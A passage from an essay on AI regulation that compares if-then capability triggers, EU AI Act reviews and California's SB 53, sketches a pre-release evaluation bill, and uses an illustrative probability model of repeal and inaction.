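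Annual reviews can also give regulators reasons to wait. Most member states saw no need to change the list of bans, because the bans had applied only since February 2025 and there was little experience with them. One member state suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. The Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover the risk, and set the idea aside for monitoring.

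### If-then commitments

Proposals for *if-then commitments* use AI capabilities as triggers. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, set out the approach in a 2024 paper. For example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users cannot easily get this help from it. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others proposed a legal version in *Science* that year, with strict requirements that would take effect automatically if AI reached certain capabilities.

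The approach appeals to both sides because they don't have to agree on when the danger will arrive. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help a novice build a weapon can accept a rule that applies only if it does. In practice, the companies will treat the rule as a limit, as will people who expect the condition to be met soon.

Companies adopted the idea before legislatures did. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Less than two years later, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause.

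Laws have since taken up only part of the proposal. Under SB 53 and the EU's code, companies write both the "if" and the "then". The AI Act does set one automatic condition, presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Developers of such models must do more to assess and reduce risk, but the condition doesn't halt release. The pacing rule in Amodei's November outline is closer to the 2024 proposals, but no legislature has adopted it.

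A bill could start with a narrower version:

1. Outside evaluators test every model above the computing threshold for a short list of dangerous abilities, before release.
2. If they find one, or if the developer has not given them enough access to look, the developer may not release the model.
3. The ban ends when an agency confirms that the safeguards work, and the developer can appeal to a court.

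Only the first step is a reporting duty. The second avoids rewarding a company for hiding a result, though evaluators could still disagree about how much access is enough. The third depends on the agency having enough staff to answer quickly.

### Repeal and inaction

Critics can reply that legislators may repeal a trigger before it takes effect, or that officials may never activate it. The methane charge, which Congress postponed for ten years before companies had paid anything, supports the first point. A trigger may be easier to repeal than a limit in force, because no company has yet spent money to comply and nobody has seen the benefits. Inaction by officials is a particular risk when the trigger depends on a finding that will anger a powerful industry.

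Defenders of these designs can answer that limits can also be weakened or delayed. New York replaced its ban on dangerous releases, the EPA repealed most of its power plant limits, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules. It is therefore useful to compare a trigger that might fail with the new campaign that supporters of limits would need without one.

The earlier model, again with invented numbers, gives a rough idea of the difference. Consider a disclosure law with a limit that starts after two years if an official makes a certain finding. At the earlier repeal rate of 0.1 a year, the clause has an 82 percent chance of surviving that long. If the official then has a 60 percent chance of making the finding, the chance of a limit is 49 percent. Under an ordinary disclosure law, the chance of a limit over the same two years is 26 percent, even at the defenders' rate of 0.15. The trigger does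 worse only if the official's chance of making the finding is below about 32 percent.

The trigger may also make the bill harder to pass. In the same model, an ordinary disclosure bill had a 70 percent chance of passing, so campaigning for one gave a 21 percent chance of a limit within two years. Campaigning for a bill with the trigger gave a better chance of a limit as long as that bill had at least a 29 percent chance of passing. If companies expect the condition to be met, they are likely to oppose the trigger almost as strongly as an immediate limit. A distant start date may not help much, since legislators removed audits from SB 53 even though the audits would not have begun until 2030.
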